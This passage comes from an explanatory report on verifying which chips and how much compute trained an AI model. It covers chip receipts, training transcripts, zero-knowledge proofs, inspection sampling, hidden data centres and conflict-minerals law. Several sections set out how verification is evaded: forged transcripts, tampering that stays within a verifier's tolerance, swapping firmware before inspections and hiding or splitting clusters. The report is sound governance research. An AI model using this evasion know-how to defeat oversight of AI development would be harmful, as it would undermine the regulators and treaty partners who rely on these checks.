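The guarantee processors would also count the computing behind a model. Whenever a chip passed on an intermediate result, such as part of the weights, a signed receipt would go with it. The receipts have to be designed to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If each receipt carried only a total, B's would show 3,000. Chip A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips had done only 3,000 operations.

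Petrie and Aarne solve this by listing every chip separately. B's receipt would show 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. A's guarantee processor would skip its own entry and add only B's, for a correct total of 3,000. If it later received a higher count for B, it would replace the old figure. They estimate that a list covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange. A developer who didn't want to reveal the exact total could publish a signed certificate showing that the total was below some limit.

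The list is more useful than the total for finding out which chips trained a model. If the receipts go back to the random starting values, an undeclared chip could hardly have worked on the weights directly, but it could still have contributed through the training data. DeepSeek used another model, R1, to improve V3's reasoning, so a complete account of V3's hardware would need receipts for R1 as well. Petrie and Aarne suggest hashing all outside data and requiring an auditor to confirm where it came from. That would be a lot of work for a training set of trillions of tokens, even if the auditor checked only samples.

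The enclosure is the hardest part to build. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four much smaller security devices on the market held the top US rating for tamper resistance, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still expected that a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. Petrie and colleagues therefore think that early versions would still need occasional physical inspections.

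### How close are these systems to use?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates the feasibility of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. A method rated "Near-term" needs engineering but no basic research, while one rated "Requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Remote attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can withstand a state | Requires R&D |
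| Attestation of AI training jobs, to a standard fit for regulation | Requires R&D |
| Metering (counting operations on the chip) | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts | Requires R&D |

The rating for training jobs now looks a little harsh. Ansari names the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation, and Asad and Grunseid have since trained on eight GPUs. But their result does not protect the chips from their owner, and eight GPUs is still far fewer than 2,048.

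The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they may not make metering easier than its rating suggests. Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner who controls the firmware may be able to interfere with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the underlying parts better ratings. It rates secure identity keys for individual chips as highly feasible, with one to three years of work, and tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible, with one to five.

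New hardware also takes time to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If the firms started in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Software that uses the protections in existing chips could arrive much sooner, but a developer could avoid it by training on chips that never report.

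## Can an outsider check a training run afterwards?

An outsider can check a training run by repeating part of it, without any report from the chips. Training is arithmetic, so anyone with the same starting weights, data and software can redo some of the steps and compare the results. Such checks can catch a developer who lies about the training data or the amount of computing. Most reveal nothing about the hardware, because their designers wanted them to work on any chip.

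### Training transcripts

A developer can allow this kind of check by keeping a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model saw them, the code and settings, the seeds, and the checkpoints saved during training. Suppose a run took 18,000 steps and the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000. A verifier could load the checkpoint from step 7,000, train on the data for the next 1,000 steps, and compare the result with the saved checkpoint from step 8,000. That would take one-eighteenth of the computing used in the original run. Repeating every segment would be more thorough, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing as all AI developers combined.

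In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an early version, proof-of-learning, to settle who owned a model. The owner hands over a transcript of the training run and the verifier repeats a few segments. Passing is meant to show that the owner did at least as much computing as training the model required, which someone who copied the weights would not have done.

The repeated segment rarely matches exactly, so the verifier has to accept a near miss. One measure of the mismatch is

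error = distance between the repeated and saved checkpoints ÷ average distance the weights moved in the two versions.

If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and ended up 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The verifier decides in advance how much error to allow.

Several research groups later produced false transcripts that passed proof-of-learning's checks. The method was also designed to stop only cheats who spent less on computing than the original run had cost. A government hiding a military model might be willing to spend more.

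In 2023 Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince the verifier that a particular dataset produced the published weights. A valid scheme would accept honest transcripts and reject false ones with high probability, whatever feasible method the developer used to cheat. Nobody knows how to prove that a scheme meets this standard, so they tested theirs against specific attacks, including all those published against proof-of-learning.

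One scheme prevents the developer from freely choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer must generate both from a seed, which it computes by hashing the whole dataset together with a short number it chooses. Changing a single record changes the seed, so the developer can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

They also found a cheap test to run on every segment. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. The verifier measures

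memorization = average error on unseen text − error on a training example

at successive checkpoints. If the developer really used the claimed data, memorization should jump at the checkpoint that follows them. The verifier only has to run the model, not train it, and a 1% sample of the data is enough. The new tests cost 1.3% as much as the original training. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be about 36,000 GPU hours, or $72,000 at the rent DeepSeek assumed, plus the cost of retraining any segment that looked suspicious.

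The tests worked on GPT-2, and the memorization effect also appeared in models with up to a billion weights. They can miss small amounts of undeclared data. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own attempts, because that data doesn't exist until training is under way. The verifier needs access to the developer's data, weights and code, which few companies would give to a rival or a foreign government.

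A transcript may name the hardware to help the verifier repeat the run, but a developer who wrote "H800" instead of "H100" could pass all the same tests. The seed rule could even destroy evidence of the hardware. It requires a publicly agreed generator for the starting weights so that a verifier can reproduce them. If that generator gives the same values on every chip, the pattern DePue used to identify Blackwell chips disappears.

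### Why a repeated run comes out differently

The rounding differences that help to tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's also stop a run repeated on another type of chip from matching exactly. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit number format. It can store 65,504 but no larger finite number, and near that limit the numbers it can store are 32 apart. Suppose a chip has to add 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

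(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

On the second line the chip needs to store −65,503. The format can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Different generations of Nvidia chips add numbers in different orders. Badash and colleagues found this by feeding carefully chosen numbers to the units that multiply matrices, which is the main operation in training. For 16-bit numbers, the A100's generation adds the first eight products to the running total and then the other eight. The H100's generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit as it adds.

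These differences add up over a run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and data order. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but weights from different types diverged further as training went on.

A verifier whose chips differ in type from those used in training can tolerate small differences in the results, as proof-of-learning does, but a cheat can exploit that tolerance. The alternative is to make both types of chip produce the same results.

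### Making the chips agree

Srivastava and colleagues have both sides calculate with extra digits and round the result after each layer of the model. Rounding removes most of the differences between their results, because those differences are in the last digits. It fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the developer's chip computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001. They get 2 and 3, so rounding has increased the difference from 0.0002 to 1.

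The developer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded values near a boundary. The auditor sees that the developer rounded down and does the same, so both get 2. The log has to leave out values far from a boundary. If the developer's chip computed 2.0001 and rounded down to 2, an auditor with 1.9999 who also rounded down would get 1.

With this method, all three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step.

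Exact agreement makes disputes easier to settle. Each side hashes its checkpoints, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. If the two final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the two sides compare the hashes for each half of the run, split the first half that differs, and repeat until they reach the first disputed stretch. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge then needs to rerun only that stretch to see who is right. A developer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

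The auditor still has to repeat the whole run to have something to compare with the original. In the tests, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Auditing V3 this way would require a cluster like DeepSeek's for two months or more. The method is better suited to a customer who suspects a cloud company of botching a small job than to a regulator with many large models to check. Srivastava and colleagues also left to future work the problem of auditing training that is spread over many chips.

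If two types of chip produce identical weights from the same log, an auditor can't tell from the weights alone which type the developer used. The log may still help identify it, because an auditor with the same type of chip should need no corrections, while one with another type would need some at almost every step. But when Srivastava and colleagues rounded more heavily, no type of chip needed corrections, so the log wouldn't help distinguish them.

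Badash and colleagues reproduce the differences between GPUs in software. Their program makes an ordinary processor multiply matrices exactly as a particular Nvidia GPU would, and it matched the real chips bit for bit in 100,000 random tests. The auditor has to know which GPU to imitate. An auditor could also use the software to test which hardware was used, by repeating a segment of training under the arithmetic rules of Nvidia's Hopper generation and then under another generation's, and checking which run reproduces the next checkpoint.

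Nobody seems to have tried this on a real training run. The software doesn't yet cover Blackwell, or more complex operations such as attention, which language models use to relate each token to earlier ones. A match would also show only that the numbers were computed by Hopper's rules, and the software can apply those rules on another processor. The software is far too slow to fake an entire frontier run, though, so a match over many randomly chosen segments would be good evidence of the chip's generation.

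### Checking a sample: OVIG and Training Witnesses

Two systems from 2026 reduce the cost by repeating only a random sample of the run. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed theirs for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt an open model:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, data and settings, and a limit on how far a repeated calculation may differ.
2. The cloud company trains the model, saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and records hashes of the checkpoints on a blockchain, where it can't alter them later.
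3. A random draw then selects 5% of the intervals between checkpoints.
4. Each member of a five-person committee repeats those intervals and compares gradients, the numbers that show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error.

OVIG compares gradients instead of weights because later operations, such as scaling, can shrink the effect of tampering before it reaches the weights. It also checks the differences at many percentiles, from the smallest to the largest, because a single overall figure can hide tampering concentrated in a few places. In one test, attackers tried to change selected answers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, while staying within the verifier's limit. With intervals of 2,000 steps, every attack succeeded against a distance check like proof-of-learning's, and none succeeded against OVIG.

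To set the limit, Su and colleagues ran honest training on nine Nvidia GPUs and one from AMD and recorded how far the gradients differed. In the main tests, the limit wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. The rate reached at most 1.1% when they reused a limit for a different dataset.

OVIG would add an estimated 14.3% to the computing for a million-step job, in which the committee would repeat 25 of 500 intervals. A company that cheated in 50 intervals would have a 93% chance of being caught, but one that cheated in a single interval would have only a 5% chance. To compensate, OVIG requires the company to pay a deposit, about $493 in this example, and the company loses some or all of it if it fails the check. That may deter a business trying to save on computing, but it would hardly deter a state evading a treaty.

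Under OVIG, a run counts as honest if it followed the published procedure on any supported hardware. The ten GPUs used to calibrate the limit included four Blackwell cards, so by design the limit allows for the rounding differences that might have identified a Blackwell chip.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way for reviewers to trust machine-learning research without repeating it. Software runs beside the training program and signs a record of every update, including short summaries of the weights and data. It immediately repeats a random 1% of the updates on the developer's own machine, to avoid mismatches between results from different chips. An outsider can then check the chain of records with far less computing than training requires. The records can also show whether a particular passage was in the training data.

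The summaries help because a 1% sample will usually miss a single false update. A developer who falsified 300 updates would be caught about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but one who falsified a single update would be caught only 1% of the time. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights will show up in the summary unless it alters many weights at once, and changes to many weights are easier for a spot check to find.

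Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The method's weak point is that the developer controls the computer that runs the recording software. Liu and Sharma disguise the part that signs the records and assume that the developer can't copy or alter it, which is a bold assumption if the developer is a government or a large AI company. The records cover the software, data and weights, but don't identify the chip.

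### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer might be more willing to accept a check that kept its data and weights secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes verifiable computing as a way to prove that a computation was done correctly, usually with much less work for the checker than repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that it had trained a model on a dataset it had committed to, while showing the verifier only hashes.

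Producing such proofs takes a great deal of computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million weights. For frontier training, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, DeepSeek's cluster would have needed about 74,000 years to train V3.

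Earlier systems also proved a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, so the systems' designers first converted the model into that form. A GPU rounds at every step, so its output would not match the converted model's.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way round both problems. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer. As in Cankaya and colleagues' design, an auditor's device on the network cables hashes the traffic so that the developer can't invent a run.

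The auditor can then challenge any step. The developer repeats it on its own GPUs and feeds the results to a program that produces the proof. The program checks that the results match the earlier hashes, then recalculates a random sample of them by the GPU's own rounding rules. This is much cheaper than proving the entire step. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss them all with a probability of

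0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They think special-purpose chips would take six to ten years. For a $100 million run of Llama 3.1-405B, they break the cost down as follows:

| Task | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
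| Making the GPUs repeat calculations exactly | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% |
| Total | About 2–10% |

The first row comes from a much smaller model on eight H100s. The second assumes better software than the current, simpler version, which adds 1.6–3.3%. Some ways of dividing a model among chips would add more overhead until somebody writes new communication software.

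The paper lists thirteen open problems, and some are serious. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to change the weights, for a full language model using the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a model with a million weights, and they say they would have to redesign the scheme if that fails. The basic design also excludes reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, so it would not cover DeepSeek-V3. The argument that such proofs are possible is plausible, but the 36-month timeline looks optimistic.

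Exact checks are also difficult because chips sometimes make errors without reporting them. The paper puts the rate at about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. At that rate, V3's training would have had between 28 and 279 such errors, and a verifier could not distinguish any single one from tampering.

### Would the wrong chips pass?

Suppose a developer trained a model on Blackwell chips, declared Hopper chips, and was honest about everything else. Most of these checks would pass it:

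| Check | Would the run pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | Yes | It tests the data and allows for differences between chips |
| Controlled rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Yes | It makes different chips agree |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Yes, if its limit covers both types | It accepts any supported chip |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Yes | It repeats updates on the developer's own chips |
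| Exact repetition by Hopper's rules (possible use of Badash and colleagues' software) | Probably not, if Blackwell rounds differently | Untested on a training run |
| Zero-knowledge proof with Hopper's rules (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Probably not, if Blackwell rounds differently | Not yet built |

The zero-knowledge scheme would, as a side effect, provide evidence of which chip trained a model. Chips such as the H100 and AMD's MI300X add and round differently, so the proof program needs a separate set of rules for each. An honest proof would work only with the rules of the chip that did the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat the need for separate rules as a nuisance and hope to generate them automatically.

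The checks that ignore the chip can still help a regulator who needs to know how much computing went into a model, since the size of the dataset and the number of steps largely determine that amount. They could also form part of a wider inspection scheme, such as the one Shavit sketched before he worked on proof-of-training-data. But even repeating V3's training exactly would probably not show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s, because the two chips should round numbers the same way.

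## How could anyone show that no other chips were used?

Even a perfect record of a declared cluster can't prove that no other chips were used, because the record would look the same if the developer had a second cluster elsewhere. Proving this takes a complete list of the chips the developer could have used and an account of what each one was doing.

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. They prefer to track chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space.

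The account has to cover hours as well as chips. If a company has 10,000 chips and declares one run of V3's size over 60 days, the chips had 14.4 million chip-hours available and the run used 2.8 million. The company would have to explain the other 11.6 million, which is enough for four more such runs. A company could cheat by using unexplained hours on listed chips, unlisted chips, or a little of each. To catch a combination of the two, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as investigating each kind of gap at half the size that would matter.

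### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to do this accounting (Chinchilla is a language model):

1. Governments record every AI chip as it leaves the factory and keep a directory of owners.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
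3. Inspectors draw chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner produces a training transcript that explains how a run arrived at those weights.
5. Inspectors test the transcript on a secure cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the run broke any rules.

A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only part of it. But that part contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different run would almost never produce the same ones. The snapshots have to come at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each one.

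Shavit's scheme was meant to catch training runs that broke rules on size or content, but it would also test a provenance claim. If a chip outside the declared cluster held a snapshot from V3's training, the claim that only the declared chips were used would be false.

Shavit acknowledges a large gap in the scheme. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no reliable way for the firmware to distinguish that work from AI training. Until somebody finds one, the scheme would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that owners submitted to monitoring.

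### How many chips to inspect

Let *f* be the share of chips in the directory that took part in an undeclared run. A chip drawn at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of being innocent. If inspectors draw *n* chips independently, the probability that all of them are innocent is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one offender is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives

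*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

With *f* at 1%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, so inspectors need 299 draws.

| Share of chips in violation | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of draws needed to find an undeclared cluster depends on the cluster's share of the chips being searched. For a given share, the total number of chips hardly matters, but a cluster of a given size is a smaller share of a larger stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. An undeclared cluster of 2,000 chips would be 1% of one company's 200,000 but about 0.01% of the world's, so a global search would take about 100 times as many draws.

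A chip used in a violation also provides no evidence if, by chance, it saved no snapshot. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average and inspections every 30 days. The chance of at least one snapshot between inspections is then 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, which raises the required number of draws from 299 to 314.

Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, within 30 days and with 90% confidence, would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. He assumed there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. With 20.2 million such chips, the number of inspectors would double. Catching a run of V3's size, a third as large, would triple that doubled number to about 1,400.

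### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula covers only chips that inspectors can sample. If 2,000 Blackwell chips are missing from the directory, inspectors could examine every listed chip and still not find them. Smuggled chips would be missing from the start, and many older chips might be too. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to find them.

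Advance notice is just as damaging, because the formula assumes that the owner can't influence which chips are drawn. Shavit points out that an owner could cheat more easily than by moving the chips used for hidden training. The owner could run old firmware that saves no snapshots, then install the approved version shortly before the visit. He suggests requiring chips to send a signed report at an earlier date to prove that the owner had updated them.

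Inspectors could also spoil the sample by drawing it all from one place. Suppose a company has 50 equal halls and all the chips it secretly used are in one of them. If the inspectors pick one hall at random and test 300 chips there, their chance of finding one of those chips is at most 2%. They would need to draw from all 50 halls, which means more travel, or have the selected servers sent to a neutral site, as Shavit proposes.

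Several owners might each lend a few chips to a shared run, so that none has a noticeable share. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one pool. That requires the much larger global sample, so he thinks it would work only for the largest runs.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues don't rely on any one method. They describe six largely independent layers for checking an international agreement, each meant to cover both known data centres and hidden ones:

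| Layer | In known data centres | Against hidden chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each job | Chips that refuse to run forbidden work | Attackers can probably defeat current versions |
| Network taps | Comparing copied traffic with declared work | Following chips from factory to destruction | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
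| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Checking that declared work explains the chips' activity | Sealed servers that refuse to run forbidden work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | Staff report secret sites | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers expose false declarations | Inconsistent answers expose secret sites | Staff may lie convincingly |
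| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A tap or a power meter can't detect chips in a building where nobody has installed one. The measures against hidden chips in those two rows are therefore separate additions to each layer, and Baker and colleagues note that they are interchangeable. Chips and servers that block forbidden work would help only once manufacturers built them, so older hardware would still have to be found another way.

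In a known data centre, the sensors could detect signs that the chips were doing more than their owner declared, such as declared jobs taking longer than they should or chips using more power than those jobs need. These measurements have a margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek declared using to train V3.

Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The missing pieces include open designs for secure chips, tamper-proof server cases, tests that catch faked code and data, and small clusters that both sides can guard. They found a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, but they want pilot projects and expert teams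 to test these solutions, including by attacking them, before anyone relies on them.

The case for relying on whistleblowers is that many people would have to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. By the sampling formula, if each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk is 94%, compared with 18% for 20 people. A state would choose loyal people and watch them, so the true figures could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that secret projects may need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the work.

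### A system for rivals who don't trust each other's chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It describes equipment that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. As in Cankaya and colleagues' design, devices on the network cables would hash the traffic so that inspectors could challenge samples of it later. Each side would use its own processors and check the other's results, so neither would have to trust a chip made by its rival.

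The proposal also includes an optional test for hidden work on known machines. Inspectors would fill a machine's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it and time the replies. Fast, correct replies would show that the machine had no room left for another model.

The paper's author, Naci, also posted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and asked readers to find mistakes. One objected that the system still needs chip tracking that both sides trust, because a government could otherwise help its companies build data centres hidden from the other side. Naci agreed that this was a very important problem, but said it was outside the paper's scope and thought its solutions were more political than technical. Cankaya and colleagues' *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* has the same limit, since it places undeclared hardware "fully outside of the scope".

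Another reader asked whether the system would require a ban on training across several data centres, since traffic leaving one site might be going to unmonitored chips. The reader suggested avoiding a ban by monitoring every authorised site and requiring each outgoing hash to match an incoming one at another site.

### How large a cluster can stay hidden?

One argument is that a serious AI cluster is too big to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives detectability as one of the main reasons to base verification on computing hardware. Large sites need huge chillers, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how to estimate their capacity from satellite images, permits and hardware specifications.

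The biggest AI data centers are clearly hard to hide. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s and draws 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. But the cluster DeepSeek declared for V3 was less than one five-hundredth of that size. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds candidate sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, where a secret site would probably not appear.

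The sites Epoch AI has identified hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, though not always to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to roughly a million. That is enough for almost 500 clusters the size of the one that trained V3, although a chip missing from public records isn't necessarily hidden.

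They also estimated how detection from outside gets harder as a data centre shrinks:

| Size, in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Detection if nobody disguises the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Difficult |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

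DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need about 2 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt threshold. DePue's best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. At up to 1.2 kilowatts each, those chips would draw at most 3.6 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

The 10-megawatt threshold is based mainly on one program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but disguise makes sites harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

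Electricity records help mostly by identifying sites to inspect, because a 10-megawatt AI site looks much like a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and says military reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might not need the grid to power them.

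Hiding chips on the seabed is less practical than it sounds. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Construction would also be conspicuous, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think a cheat would find it much easier to hide chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

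### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might not need one large building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. The companies might notice the traffic between the parts if they compared records, but infrequent traffic would be harder to spot. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised the parts of the run only once every 38 minutes, and a developer hiding a run could also vary the timing to disguise the pattern.

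*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a harder case, in which a model like Llama 3.1-405B is trained over home internet connections at sites with no more than 16 H100s each. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours, which 220 such sites could supply in a year if the slow connections didn't slow training. In practice they would, so more sites would be needed, but each would still be far too small to see from above.

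Mueller, a sceptic cited by Ansari, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. This seems premature, since the largest models that Ansari mentions startups training in a decentralised way had 10 billion weights, while V3 has 671 billion. But a treaty would have to last for years, and Ansari thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the methods keep improving.

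*The Closing Window* (2026) lists possible responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Governments could also monitor smaller clusters, but this would require more intrusive checks on more people.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory could still work here, because neither depends on the size of a building. Factory tracking is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before it began. Today, those chips would be nearly all of the 20.2 million.

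## What did conflict-minerals reporting achieve?

Companies now ask far more questions about their metal than they used to, but most still can't say where it came from. The violence that the American conflict-minerals law was meant to reduce has not fallen. Conflict-minerals laws rely on a choke point, a stage of a supply chain with so few firms that checking them covers most of the trade. Tracking every AI chip from the factory would also use a choke point.

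### Armed groups and the metal in a phone

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported on the conflict-minerals trade since 2010. Its *Conflict Minerals* (2024) cites an estimate that 120 armed groups were active in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2020. Many of them make money from tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Tantalum is used to store energy in phones and computers, and tin to solder their parts together. People dig much of the ore by hand at small "artisanal" sites. An armed group may charge the diggers a daily fee to enter and the traders a monthly one.

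Congress expected that if manufacturers stopped buying metal that funded these armed groups, the groups would have less money and more reason to stop fighting. It therefore passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, in July 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, issued the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

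### How section 1502 works

A company that files with the SEC goes through up to four steps:

1. It works out whether any of the four metals is necessary to make its products or to make them function.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", which usually means sending its suppliers a questionnaire.
3. If the metal may have come from Congo or its nine neighbours, and not from scrap, the company must exercise due diligence. It tries to establish the source, the chain of custody and whether armed groups benefited.
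4. It files a public form and, if its investigation has not ruled out the region, attaches a longer conflict minerals report.

The law doesn't ban buying conflict minerals. Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that finds its purchases supported the conflict only has to report it. Any punishment would have to come from customers and investors.

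The SEC's conflict-minerals rule originally required companies to name, in their reports and on their websites, any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and again in August 2015, that forcing companies to say this violated their right to free speech. SEC staff then told companies that they could leave out the label, and that they needed an independent audit of their report only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". This gave companies a good reason not to use the phrase. None of the 100 filings that GAO sampled from 2023 used it, and only seven of that year's 1,017 filers submitted an audit.

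In April 2017 the SEC's staff went further and said they would not pursue companies for skipping the due diligence step, according to the National Law Review. The statement doesn't bind the commissioners, who could still enforce the full rule. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?*, most companies have kept attaching the longer report, partly because they weren't sure how to apply the statement. The water equipment maker Xylem's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026) is one example.

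The rule therefore still requires companies to file, but they face little risk if they investigate poorly. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* reports no notable regulatory change since the 2017 statement. A repeal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7085* (2026), reached the House calendar in March 2026.

On 2 June, two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements. One of them, Bill Huizenga, also introduced the Chip Security Act. They argue that the rule drives American firms out of Central Africa and leaves the mines to China. They also cite a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. That would average about $537,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014.

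The president can have the rule waived for up to two years on national security grounds. To end it permanently, he would have to certify to Congress that no armed group still takes part in the trade and benefits from it. That certification would be hard to reconcile with recent reports from the mines. No decision appears to have followed the letter.

### The European version

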